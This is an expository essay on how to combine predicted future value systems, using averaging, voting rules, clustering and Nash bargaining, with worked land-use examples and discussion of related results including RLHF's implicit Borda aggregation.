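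In version B, the wild landscape wins only if k is above 0.96. A forecaster who knows that k lies between 0.5 and 2 can't choose between wild and settled land, but she can rule out the mixed landscape, because both others beat it for every k in that range.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, proves a more general form of the theorem that fits this situation. When individuals and society may leave some options unranked, a set of weighted sums replaces the single sum. Approximate comparisons are enough whenever the same option wins under every sum in the set. Otherwise, the government knows which comparison to investigate further, which in version B is the one between clusters 1 and 2.

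### The smooth minimum

In Armstrong's population ethics case, one way to combine theories was a smooth minimum, which stays near the lowest score. Its general form has a setting, T, for how closely it does so:

M(x) = −T × ln(Σᵢ pᵢ × e^(−uᵢ(x)/T))

The result is close to the lowest score that any cluster gives when T is very small, and close to the ordinary average when T is very large. The earlier example used T = 1. In version B of the land example, each of the three options wins at some value of T.

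| Setting | Wild | Mixed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| T = 5 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| T = 20 | 3.90 | 2.12 | 3.77 |
| Ordinary average | 4.50 | 2.35 | 4.30 |

At T = 1, the mixed landscape wins because it scores at least 1 in every predicted future, while leaving the land wild scores 0 in 55% of them. Raising a score from 0 to 1 matters more than raising it from 1 to 10, because the term e^(−u) falls by 0.63 over the first range and by only 0.37 over the second.

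This is sensible if a score of 0 means catastrophe and a score of 1 means survival. It is much less so if both are merely disappointing, as they seem to be here. In 85% of the predicted futures, people would get a landscape they find nearly as bad as losing. So choosing T requires knowing something about what the low scores mean.

Unlike an ordinary average, the smooth minimum also depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 5 points to every score in cluster 2 doesn't change its people's preferences, but at T = 1 the wild landscape now beats the mixed one by 1.88 to 1.79. Cluster 2 then seems so well off that its losses hardly count. A forecaster who uses this method must therefore compare levels of well-being between futures as well as differences.

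The smooth minimum also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose there were only clusters 1 and 2, each with a 50% share, and the government could toss a coin between wild and settled land. In version B, people in both clusters would prefer the toss, with an expected score of 5, to the mixed landscape, which they score 1. But the smooth minimum at T = 1 is 1 for the mixed landscape and 0.69 for either outcome of the toss, so the government would choose the mixed landscape against the preference of both clusters. It could avoid this by applying the formula to expected scores, but the toss would then score 5, higher than either of its possible outcomes. The axioms of expected utility theory rule out a gamble being better than all of its outcomes. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding disasters may accept one of these results.

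### A value system in the middle

The other kind of average treats value systems as points in a space and looks for a point near all of them. If d is the distance between two value systems, then

median = the v with the smallest Σᵢ pᵢ × d(v, vᵢ)

mean = the v with the smallest Σᵢ pᵢ × d(v, vᵢ)²

Suppose that value systems differ only in how much people value wild nature for its own sake, on a scale from 0 to 10. People are at 0 in 60% of the predicted futures and at 10 in the other 40%. The weighted total distance from a point v on this scale to those positions is 0.6v + 0.4(10 − v), or 4 + 0.2v, which is smallest when v is 0, so the median is 0. The mean is 4, where the weighted total squared distance is smallest, although nobody in any predicted future holds that position.

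Suppose 60% of the predicted values are at 0 and 40% are at 10, so the mean is 4 and the median is 0. If the shares reverse, the mean moves to 6 while the median jumps to 10. With shares of exactly 50%, every point from 0 to 10 is a median. A forecaster who can't tell 40% from 60% would do better with the mean, because its error is limited. The median is better when she distrusts her measurements of extreme views, because on a single line it depends only on the order of the positions and their shares. If the 40% were at 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 400 and the median would stay at 0.

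When the value systems consist of scores on a common scale and distance is measured in a straight line, the mean gives the same numbers as before. For the three clusters in version B, these are 4.5 for wild, 2.35 for mixed and 4.3 for settled. The median can differ. If the distance between two value systems is the sum of their differences on each option, one can find the median separately for each option. In version B, it is 0 for wild, 1 for mixed and 2 for settled. Settlement wins with the score given by cluster 3, the smallest cluster, because that score lies between those of the other two clusters.

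Real value systems cover far more than three options, so a forecaster needs a way to measure how far apart they are. Dearnaley compares their answers to ethical questions. The distance could be the proportion of answers that differ, with more weight for important questions. It could also account for how bad each answer is by the other system's standards. He mentions measures resembling the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to compare probability distributions. It adds up p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p and q are the probabilities of an answer under the two distributions.

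None of these settles what the distance is. The proportion of different answers depends on which questions are asked. Suppose one society agrees with ours about families and disagrees about land, and another does the reverse. If 70% of the questions concern land and 30% concern families, the first society is more than twice as far from us as the second, but reversing the proportions makes it less than half as far. Weighting questions by importance doesn't help much, because societies also disagree about what is important, and using each side's own scores to judge the other's answers again requires a common scale.

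The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. If 90% of people in one society would answer yes to a question and 50% would in another, the divergence is 0.37 from the first to the second and 0.51 from the second to the first. Two forecasters who measure distance differently could agree on every predicted future and still disagree about which value system is in the middle. To settle on one measure, they would first need to agree on what it is for.

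Dearnaley also describes a way to avoid measuring distance. People in each of many alternative histories would score the outcomes or values of all the histories, including their own. He expects that nearly everyone would put their own first, that these preferences would cancel out, and that the most widely acceptable values would then win. But the preferences cancel only if no group of similar histories is much larger than the others. In version B, the wild landscape's entire average of 4.5 comes from people in cluster 1. It wins because there are more histories like theirs, even though people everywhere else score it 0.

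## Voting among the predicted values

Voting needs only rankings, whereas averaging needs scores on a common scale, which a forecaster of distant values will rarely have. The forecaster can treat each predicted future as a voter whose ballot ranks the options by its people's preferences, and count each ballot in proportion to that future's weight. The examples here again use the forecast shares as weights.

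### Counting the rankings

In the land example, the winning landscape depends on the voting rule. From first to last, 45% of the ballots rank the landscapes wild, mixed, settled; 40% rank them settled, mixed, wild; and 15% rank them mixed, settled, wild.

| Rule | Wild | Mixed | Settled | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first choices | 45% | 15% | 40% | Wild |
| Runoff: votes after dropping the mixed landscape | 45% | – | 55% | Settled |
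| Borda: points per 100 ballots | 90 | 115 | 95 | Mixed |
| Pairwise majority: contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | Mixed |

Plurality counts only first choices. A runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to their next choices. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so a ballot ranking three options gives them 2, 1 and 0 points.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. The mixed landscape is the Condorcet winner here, beating the wild landscape by 55% to 45% and the settled one by 60% to 40%. The wild landscape loses to each of the others by 45% to 55%. It wins under plurality only because the people who rank it last divide their first choices between the other two options. Baum argues that a society has no single aggregate view, only the views that different methods of aggregation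 produce, and in this case three common methods produce three different views from one forecast.

These results are the same in versions A and B. The Borda count and pairwise majority choose the mixed landscape in both. In version A this is a good choice, since the mixed landscape also has the highest average score. In version B it has the lowest average, and people in 85% of the predicted futures score it 1 out of 10.

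The loss can be much greater. Suppose clusters 1 and 2 each had 49.5% of the weight and scored the mixed landscape barely above 0, and cluster 3 had the other 1%. The mixed landscape would still win under both rules, even though its average score would be about 0.1 and the wild landscape's would be 4.95.

Voting does have an advantage in the land example, where nobody can tell a 45% share from a 40% one, because its result is less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The mixed landscape stays the Condorcet winner until cluster 1 or cluster 2 has at least half the weight, whereas in version B a shift of two percentage points changed which option had the highest average.

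### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the forecast were as follows.

| Share | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Wild, mixed, settled |
| 35% | Mixed, settled, wild |
| 25% | Settled, wild, mixed |

The wild landscape now beats the mixed one by 65% to 35%, the mixed beats the settled by 75% to 25%, and the settled beats the wild by 60% to 40%. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each predicted future ranks the landscapes consistently (a future whose own values are circular is a separate problem). Whatever the government chooses, a majority would prefer another option. If it holds two pairwise votes in succession, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

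The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that trouble of this kind can't be designed away. He considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and return one overall ranking without circles. He then set three conditions:

- If everybody ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
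- No voter's ranking prevails regardless of what the others want.

No rule satisfies all of them. Pairwise majority does meet the three conditions, but it sometimes returns a circle instead of a ranking.

The Borda count always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, but it violates the condition about X and Y. In the cycle, it gives the mixed landscape 110 points, the wild one 105 and the settled one 85. If a new law prohibited settlement, the wild landscape would beat the mixed one by 65% to 35%, even though nobody had changed their mind about either. Plurality also violates the condition. In the original land example, removing the settled landscape changes the winner from wild to mixed.

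A government could also adopt the ranking of the most probable future and ignore the rest. For a given set of weights, this breaks only the rule against dictators. Planners ordinarily do this when they act on their central forecast, although it would be intolerable to let one living voter decide for all the others.

Averaging avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses scores, while the theorem covers only rules based on rankings. If the scores share a common scale, the comparison between two options depends only on their scores. Normalising the scores can make the comparison depend on other options too, as it did when somebody added a reservoir to the list.

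Another response to a cycle is to choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the options' probabilities so that no rival would, on average, beat the option drawn. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The margins above are 50 points for mixed over settled, 30 for wild over mixed and 20 for settled over wild, so the lottery gives the wild landscape a 50% chance, the settled one 30% and the mixed one 20%. Against the mixed landscape, the lottery gains an average of 15 points from drawing the wild one (0.5 × 30) and loses an average of 15 from drawing the settled one (0.3 × 50), so its average margin is zero.

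When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so it doesn't give each group of futures a chance in proportion to its size. When the ballots are exact rankings, it also ignores strength of preference, as the other rules do.

### Values on a line and in a space

Cycles cannot occur when rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line where everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the three landscapes are ordered from least to most developed, all the ballots in the original land example fit this pattern. In the example with a cycle, 25% of the ballots do not fit because they rank the mixed landscape last, below both extremes.

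When rankings are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. It beats any rival to its left because the median voter and everyone further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats rivals to its right for the same reason. In the land example, 45% of the ballots peak to the left of the mixed landscape and 40% to the right, so the median ballot peaks at the mixed landscape.

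Value systems seldom differ along a single dimension, and in two or more dimensions the median voter result usually fails. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a policy no majority would replace normally exists only if voters are very exactly balanced around it, with those on one side offset by others directly opposite. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without this balance, if people prefer policies closer to their favourite, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

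Suppose the government decides how far to extend nature reserves and how much more to spend on new towns, both measured from today's level. In three equally probable futures, the favourite policies are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 9). The table gives each policy's distance from these three favourites, starting with a compromise.

| Policy | From (0, 0) | From (10, 0) | From (5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
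| (5, −2) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| (−4, 3) | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| (14, 13) | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |

For each policy, people in two of the three futures prefer it to the one above. Yet in all three futures, people prefer the compromise at the top to the policy at the bottom. McKelvey's theorem shows that such paths exist, but it doesn't show that a sensible procedure would follow one. A forecaster comparing a short list of policies may still find a Condorcet winner, but she can't count on finding one, and that policy might not have won if the list had included others.

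### Letting the futures judge one another

In Dearnaley's procedure, people in many sampled histories judge one another's values, so the candidates are value systems rather than the policies considered so far. If people rank these value systems instead of scoring them, the voting rule determines whether self-preference averages out as he expects. Suppose there are 100 samples and each ranks its own values first. Under plurality, every value system gets one vote, and all 100 tie. Under the Borda count, every value system gets 99 points from its own sample. This adds the same amount to every total, so this self-preference cancels exactly, as he expects, and the order depends only on the rankings from other samples.

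A preference for similar values doesn't cancel in the same way. Suppose that 60 of the samples belong to one group and 40 to an opposed one, and that people in each group rank all its members above all outsiders. Members of the larger group then average 53.5 Borda points per ballot, and members of the smaller group average 43.5. As with averaged scores, the larger group wins because it has more members.

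A third group can change this. Suppose the groups have 45, 40 and 15 members, and people rank the groups as the three clusters rank the landscapes, again with their own group first. The groups then average about 47, 50 and 56 points. The smallest group wins because both large groups rank it second. The procedure finds a compromise if the sample contains one, but it can't produce one otherwise. This limit matters because Dearnaley himself suspects that societies split into opposed groups where no sensible compromise exists.

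He also notes that if people in all the alternative histories used this procedure to guide their own development, the histories would tend to converge and those people would no longer supply independent opinions. He therefore thinks the simulation may have to assume that nobody else uses the procedure.

*Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) gives some support for drawing the candidates from among the voters. It treats opinions as points in a space and rates each candidate by its average distance from the voters, where lower is better. In its opening example, the candidates are at −1 and 1. Just under half of the voters are at −1 and the rest are slightly to the right of 0, so the candidate at 1 wins narrowly, even though its average distance is about 1.5 and the loser's is about 0.5.

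This ratio of 3 is the worst that majority rule can do with two candidates. If both candidates are drawn at random from the voters and opinions lie on a line, the expected ratio is at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. If they are drawn at random from some other population, it can reach 2. For candidates drawn from the voters in a general space, Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit slightly below 2 and conjecture that the true limit is 1.5.

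With more candidates, the choice of voting rule matters a great deal. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) shows that the Borda count's expected ratio stays below a fixed number however many candidates there are. The expected ratio can grow in proportion to the number of candidates under plurality, and also under a veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate.

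These results favour using the Borda count rather than plurality in Dearnaley's procedure. But they assume that everyone's dislike of a value system equals its distance from their own, measured on the same scale. Under this assumption, a tolerant society and an intolerant one that are equally far from a third society's values must dislike those values equally. The guarantees also hold only on average over random draws, so a particular draw may do worse.

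### How many simulated futures are enough

A forecaster who runs a model of society many times can calculate how many runs she needs. Hoeffding's bound gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest error she will accept in a cluster's share and δ is the chance of a larger one. For an error of 2 percentage points and a confidence of 95%, n is about 4,600. This is a cautious figure, and the usual approximation for opinion polls gives about 2,400. To get all three clusters' shares within 2 points at once, the bound requires about 6,000. The number of possible futures makes no difference, but the runs have to be independent.

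More runs do not correct a biased model. If the model puts cluster 1 at 45% when its true share is 35%, a million runs will bring the estimate very close to 45%. The model might also get the shares right but the rankings wrong. If it wrongly predicted that people in cluster 3 prefer settlement to the mixed landscape, settlement would win the Borda count by 110 points to 100 and become the Condorcet winner, regardless of the number of runs.

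When the vote is close, even a large unbiased sample may not be enough to predict the outcome. In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah try to use some of the ballots to predict the complete ranking a voting rule would produce from all of them. For the Borda count with at least seven options, they construct elections in which every sample of a given size leads to the wrong ranking, even when that size is all the ballots but one.

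Those elections are deliberately borderline. In simulations where most ballots resembled one central ranking, Micha and Shah could predict the full ranking under most rules with at least 98% accuracy from 3% of the ballots. When every ranking was equally likely, accuracy was at most 4% for most rules. A forecast of values a century ahead may well be closer to the second case, although predicting only the winner is easier than predicting the full ranking.

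*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) reports that the outcomes of many real elections were also very sensitive to small random changes in the ballots.

### Voting with predicted preferences

Computer scientists have already built systems that predict preferences that living people haven't expressed, then hold a vote among them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes one that decides what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and every option will hurt somebody. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where about 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between pairs of such accidents, or about 14 each.

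The system learns a model of each person's preferences, then combines these into one summary model of society. When a new dilemma arises, the system derives a distribution of rankings from the summary and applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters for the two standard kinds of summary model they consider, because the option with the highest typical value in the summary wins or ties for first place under plurality, the Borda count and most other common rules.

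This agreement comes from the summary, not the people. In the land example, plurality and the Borda count have different outright winners, so neither kind of summary could produce those ballots. Such a summary represents society as one typical judgement with random variation around it, so opposed clusters are lost before the votes are counted.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, let the individual models vote without summarising them first. They worked with a non-profit that decides which recipient, such as a food pantry, gets each food donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each made about 100 comparisons, from which the system learned to rank hundreds of recipients on that person's behalf. It correctly predicted their choices between two recipients about 90% of the time.

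The researchers wanted a rule that gives the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses, so the model often swaps neighbours on a person's list but rarely swaps options far apart. They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option leads another by a moderate margin on the true ballots, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

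They also proved that rules which follow pairwise majorities are not robust in this way. Suppose that 55% of voters rank X first and Y second out of ten options, while 45% rank Y first and X last. Suppose also that the predictions order neighbouring options correctly 80% of the time and almost never confuse the top of a list with the bottom. X should beat Y by 55% to 45%, but only about 44% of the predicted ballots (80% of the 55%) put X above Y, so Y wins, and adding more voters makes this error more certain.

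The Borda count gives a stable result here, but not the one the majority prefers. On the true ballots, X averages about 5 points and Y about 8.5, so Y leads even without prediction errors. A rule is robust in this sense if prediction errors don't change its result, but that doesn't show the result is the right one.

Kahng and colleagues also simulated Borda elections with 100 voters and 40 options. In the simulations they describe in most detail, no two options swapped places at the three lowest of nine noise levels. At higher levels, swaps were less common between options whose scores were further apart. They used the Borda count in the food system partly because it is easy to explain to the people concerned.

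Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures more generally that the Borda count best preserves the outcome when random errors corrupt the ballots, among fair methods that give no voter much influence and never elect an option that loses every pairwise contest. Plurality is excluded because it can elect such an option, as it does in the land example. So far Heilman has established the conjecture only for three candidates and very heavy corruption.

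All this assumes that the errors in different ballots are independent, which is reasonable when a system learns each person's preferences from that person's own choices. The food system's designers could also ask a donor whether they had predicted her correctly. But the ballots of predicted futures all come from the same theory of cultural change, so a mistake in the theory may skew every ballot in the same direction.

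### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A forecaster can use the Borda count without meaning to. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a single scoring model to all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this standard method implicitly combines people's preferences by the Borda count when the people differ in ways the data don't record.

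The land example shows why. If somebody pooled comparisons from all the predicted futures, the mixed landscape would win 55% of its comparisons with the wild one and 60% of those with the settled one, for an average of 57.5%. The wild landscape would average 45% and the settled one 47.5%. These averages are the Borda totals of 115, 90 and 95 divided by two, and the fitted scores give the same ranking.

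According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a model concentrates more on the Borda winner when developers let training move it further from its starting behaviour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that systems trained this way inherit the Borda count's known faults, including that it sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner. Contributors who understand the rule could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply.

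There is better news when people's choices are slightly inconsistent, because the inconsistency carries information about strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers one option will choose the other fairly often, while someone who strongly prefers it hardly ever will. Suppose that the odds of choosing the better option are 3 to 2 when it is one point ahead, and that every further point multiplies the odds by 1.5. The Borda totals for the land example then become:

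| Comparisons | Wild | Mixed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent, versions A and B | 90 | 115 | 95 |
| Slightly inconsistent, version A | 91 | 121 | 88 |
| Slightly inconsistent, version B | 110 | 82 | 108 |

In both versions, the inconsistent choices put the three landscapes in the same order as their average scores. In version B, people in clusters 1 and 2 choose between their second and third options almost at random, so being second no longer helps the mixed landscape much.

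Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove a guarantee for choices of this kind. A rule's distortion is the best available average score divided by the average score of the rule's choice, in the worst case. With exact rankings, the Borda count's distortion has no limit, as the example with the 1% cluster suggests. With inconsistent choices and a large number of voters, it is at most

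β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how consistent people are when scores run from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. In the table β is about 4.1, which makes the bound 4.2, so the Borda winner must have at least 24% of the best average score. Maximal lotteries have half the distortion, which guarantees 48%. Plurality can do far worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of options limits it.

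A forecaster should therefore record how consistently people in each predicted future would choose, rather than reduce each future to a single ranking. But the method assumes that inconsistency means the same thing everywhere. If one culture taught its children to answer firmly even when they hardly cared, its mild preferences would count as strong ones. Alipour and Goyal use a single β for all voters, and for predicted societies this assumes a common scale.

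Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In version B, the distribution would ideally show that the mixed landscape suits a few futures very well and most of them badly, which a single score hides. In their experiments with chatbots, the method detected that the people giving feedback differed, and it made the chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safety training.

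### Borda under moral uncertainty

*Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (MacAskill, 2016) makes a philosophical case for using the Borda count when a person is unsure which moral theory is true, and some theories only rank options or give scores that can't be compared across theories. MacAskill treats each theory as a voter, weighted by how much the person believes it. A forecaster with rankings from several predicted futures has much the same problem.

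Plurality ignores everything below first place, so it can choose an option that most theories rank last. MacAskill argues against Condorcet methods on the grounds that becoming more confident in a theory should not lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. Any method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one can violate this condition once there are enough options. If a government used such a method, learning that cluster 2 was more probable could move its decision away from what people in cluster 2 want. The Borda count never has this effect, because giving a ranking more weight helps an option more the higher that ranking places it.

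Christian Tarsney replied in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) that the Borda count implicitly relies on the scores it was supposed to do without. It treats the step from first place to second as equal to the step from second to third, but a ranking gives no basis for this. In version B, for example, the steps for people in cluster 1 are 9 points and 1 point.

He also objects that the result depends on how one divides up the options. In the cycle, the mixed landscape wins with 110 points to the wild one's 105. If the government again lists the wild landscape twice, once for each footpath, and tied options share their points, each wild option gets 155 points and the mixed one 145. MacAskill answers by giving each option a size, so that the two footpath options together count as one. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign sizes that keeps irrelevant facts about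 the situation from affecting the choice. The same doubt applies to weighting options in variance normalisation.

Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything B beats, and the rule permits any option that no other option covers. In the original land example, only the mixed landscape is permitted. In the cycle, all three options are permitted, so the rule avoids picking an arbitrary winner and leaves the government to choose for some other reason. His objection to the Borda count's equal steps is convincing, but the uncovered set doesn't measure strength of preference either, and it too picks the mixed landscape in version B.

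The question of sizes can't be avoided when there are infinitely many options, such as when an AI system must choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet. Since nobody can count how many policies are worse than a given one, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia measure volumes instead in *Policy Aggregation*. They represent a policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. A person's ranking then determines what fraction of that shape is worse than a given policy, and the Borda count can use this fraction in place of points.

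In a simple version, the government may leave any share of the land wild, from none to all. People in cluster 1 always want more wild land, and people in cluster 2 always want less. People in cluster 3 want half and dislike departures in either direction equally. Leaving half the land wild beats 50% of the policies according to clusters 1 and 2 and every other policy according to cluster 3. Its weighted average is 57.5%, compared with 45% for leaving all the land wild and 40% for leaving none, so leaving half wins.

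These fractions depend on measuring policies by area. If most of the possible settlers would live on a small part of the land, measuring policies by the number of settlers would give different fractions for the same preferences, and perhaps a different winner.

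## When the predictions fall into separate groups

Averaging and voting both do badly in version B of the land example, where two large clusters have opposite preferences and rate the mixed landscape as nearly as bad as losing. Whether such groups can compromise depends partly on how they arose.

### How a forecast gets two peaks

Let x stand for a society's leaning on the land, from −1 (settle it all) through 0 (undecided) to 1 (leave it all wild). A standard equation for a bifurcation is

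dx/dt = r × x − x³

The left side is how fast the leaning changes, and r measures how strongly a leaning reinforces itself. When r is negative, any leaning fades and society returns to the middle. When r is positive, a small leaning grows until the x³ term stops it at √r or −√r. The bifurcation happens when r passes zero, perhaps because politicians have begun to campaign on the issue. With r = 1, two societies that start almost at the middle develop as follows.

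| Time | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Real societies also receive random pushes from droughts, scandals and popular books. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit of time, and society starts with a tiny leaning of 0.005 towards wilderness. About 53% of histories then end near 1 and 47% near −1, which is the ratio of cluster 1 to cluster 2 in the land example. Hardly any end near the average of 0.06. (The third cluster would need another resting point in the middle, which an extra x⁵ term can provide.)

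Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that longer reflection would bring the groups back together. They compare moral reflection to a partly random walk, in which two people who leave the same spot are still close after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart. The recent spread of liberal values is weak evidence that views will converge, because history could have gone differently. If China had had the industrial revolution, for example, modern values might be less individualistic. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best.

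If many people's values drifted in random walks, they would spread into one broad hump, densest near the starting point, rather than into separate groups. Forming separate groups requires something like the self-reinforcing lead in the equation. Forethought also sets a demanding standard for convergence, since people must agree closely enough to want nearly the same future for the whole cosmos. Two societies could fall far short of that and still agree about a tract of land.

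### Finding the groups

A forecaster with thousands of simulated futures could use a clustering method such as k-means to look for groups. She chooses the number of groups, and k-means places one centre for each to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each value system to its nearest centre.

The result depends on how she measures distance. Suppose four equally probable societies score wild land either 0 or 10 and large families either 0 or 6, with each combination occurring once. If she asks for two groups, the method separates the societies by their views on land, because the gap of 10 is larger than the gap of 6. If she gives family questions twice as much weight, the gap on families grows to 12 and the method separates the societies by their views on families instead. A government interested only in land might then find that each group contains one society that scores wild land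 0 and one that scores it 10.

She also chooses the number of groups. With the original distances, the total is 136 for one group, 36 for two, 18 for three and 0 for four. The total never rises as groups are added, so she can't choose the number by looking for the lowest total. A common rule of thumb is to stop after the last big drop, which here means two groups. But the drop from 136 to 36 is 74%, and splitting opinions spread evenly along a line into two halves reduces the total by 75%. A big drop therefore doesn't show a gap between the groups.

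If she has a working model of the society, she can test the groups directly by stopping a history partway and restarting it a hundred times with new random pushes. She then does the same for histories heading to the other groups. If nearly all the restarts of each history end in the same group, something in the society's development is keeping the groups apart. If the restarts are spread across the groups, the boundaries are probably a product of the method.

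These choices matter less if each group is weighted by its share of the forecast, because splitting a 40% group into two groups of 20% leaves their combined weight unchanged. If all groups are weighted equally, a group gains influence by being split, as cluster 2 did when the forecaster divided it into farmers and town-builders. Splitting cluster 1 instead would make the wild landscape win version B with an average of 5. Clustering helps to find out who disagrees with whom, but the number of groups shouldn't determine anyone's weight.

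### Does a split rule out a compromise?

Dearnaley suspects that a sensible compromise, if there were one, would probably have prevented the split. This treats the split as evidence that no such compromise exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how societies come to split. Suppose half of all divisive issues allow a sensible compromise. If societies split over 20% of the issues that allow one and 80% of those that don't, then learning of a split lowers the chance that a compromise exists from 50% to 20%. If they split equally often over both kinds of issue, the chance stays at 50%.

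The inference is reasonable when people knew about the compromise, were free to adopt it, and deliberately chose between the paths. If a society spent decades debating plans for villages inside nature reserves, and every plan collapsed because both sides hated it, the government should take that as a warning.

The inference is much weaker when chance decided the outcome. In the parallel-worlds experiments, for example, the parties' final positions gave little evidence about whether a middle course would have satisfied both. Similarly, the middle is unstable in the equation whenever r is positive, but r could be positive because people dislike the mixed landscape or because they copy their neighbours.

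The two groups also live in different histories. Nearly everyone comes to love wilderness in one and towns in the other, so neither group has any reason to look for a compromise. Only the government deciding today has to consider both, and it may have options that nobody had when the societies split, such as a new way of building that leaves most of the ground untouched. Dearnaley's remark is therefore a reason to examine a proposed compromise carefully, but not to stop looking for one.

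### A coin toss as a test

A simple test of a compromise is whether people in each large cluster would prefer it to a fair coin toss between the extremes. In the land example, a toss between wild and settled land is worth 5 to each of clusters 1 and 2. The mixed landscape passes in version A, where it is worth 6 to each cluster, but fails in version B, where it is worth only 1.

Economists use a similar standard for bargaining. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* explains that the two best-known solutions to bargaining problems both give the parties better prospects than tossing a coin to decide who gets their first choice. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) lists such a requirement, midpoint domination, among the "classical and uncontroversial" ones.

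The test doesn't need the clusters' scores to be on a common scale. An option passes if its score is above the midpoint between a cluster's scores for the two extremes. Doubling all of that cluster's scores or adding 5 to each doesn't change whether the option passes.

A large majority could object that a fair coin favours the minority. If cluster 1 had 90% of the weight and cluster 2 had 10%, a coin weighted 90 to 10 would be worth 9 to cluster 1, so a compromise worth 6 would look like a bad deal. A fair coin suits groups of similar size, or groups whose sizes the forecaster can't tell apart. For clusters 1 and 2, a coin weighted 45 to 40 gives 5.3 and 4.7, which leads to the same outcome as a fair coin.

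### Bargaining and the Nash product

The test can reject a compromise, but it doesn't choose anything else. Bargaining theory does. It asks what parties should settle on when all of them can gain from an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with the theories as the parties. They use a weighted version of the mathematician John Nash's solution, which chooses the option with the highest product

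N(x) = Πᵢ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(x) is party i's score for option x, pᵢ is its weight, and dᵢ is its score if the parties fail to agree. Together, the dᵢ form the disagreement point. Multiplying one party's scores by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so this method doesn't need a common scale either. It also protects every party, because an option has a product of zero if it leaves anyone no better off than they would be without an agreement.

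The options can include lotteries. In version B, the disagreement point can be set at zero, the lowest score for any landscape in each cluster. A lottery with a 45% chance of wild land and a 55% chance of settled land has an expected score of 4.5 in cluster 1, 5.5 in cluster 2 and 1.1 in cluster 3.

| Option in version B | Nash product |
|---|---|
| Wild for certain | 0 |
| Settled for certain | 0 |
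| Mixed for certain | 1.41 |
| 45% wild, 55% settled | 3.95 |
| 44% wild, 9% mixed, 47% settled | 4.03 |

In version A, choosing the mixed landscape outright gives a product of 6.48, and no lottery does better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example in which one theory scores three options 1, 0.7 and 0, and another scores them 0, 0.7 and 1. The middle option wins outright if each theory has between 30% and 70% of the weight. More generally, a compromise that gives each side a fraction c of what it could gain wins outright when neither side's weight exceeds c. With equal weights, c must be at least a half, which is almost exactly the coin-toss test.

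A government may be reluctant to decide the future of a territory by lot, because one of the large clusters would get nothing after the draw. But choosing the wild landscape outright also gives cluster 2 nothing, without even giving it a chance. The lottery's average score is only slightly lower, at 4.39 with 45% and 55% chances, compared with 4.5 for wild land.

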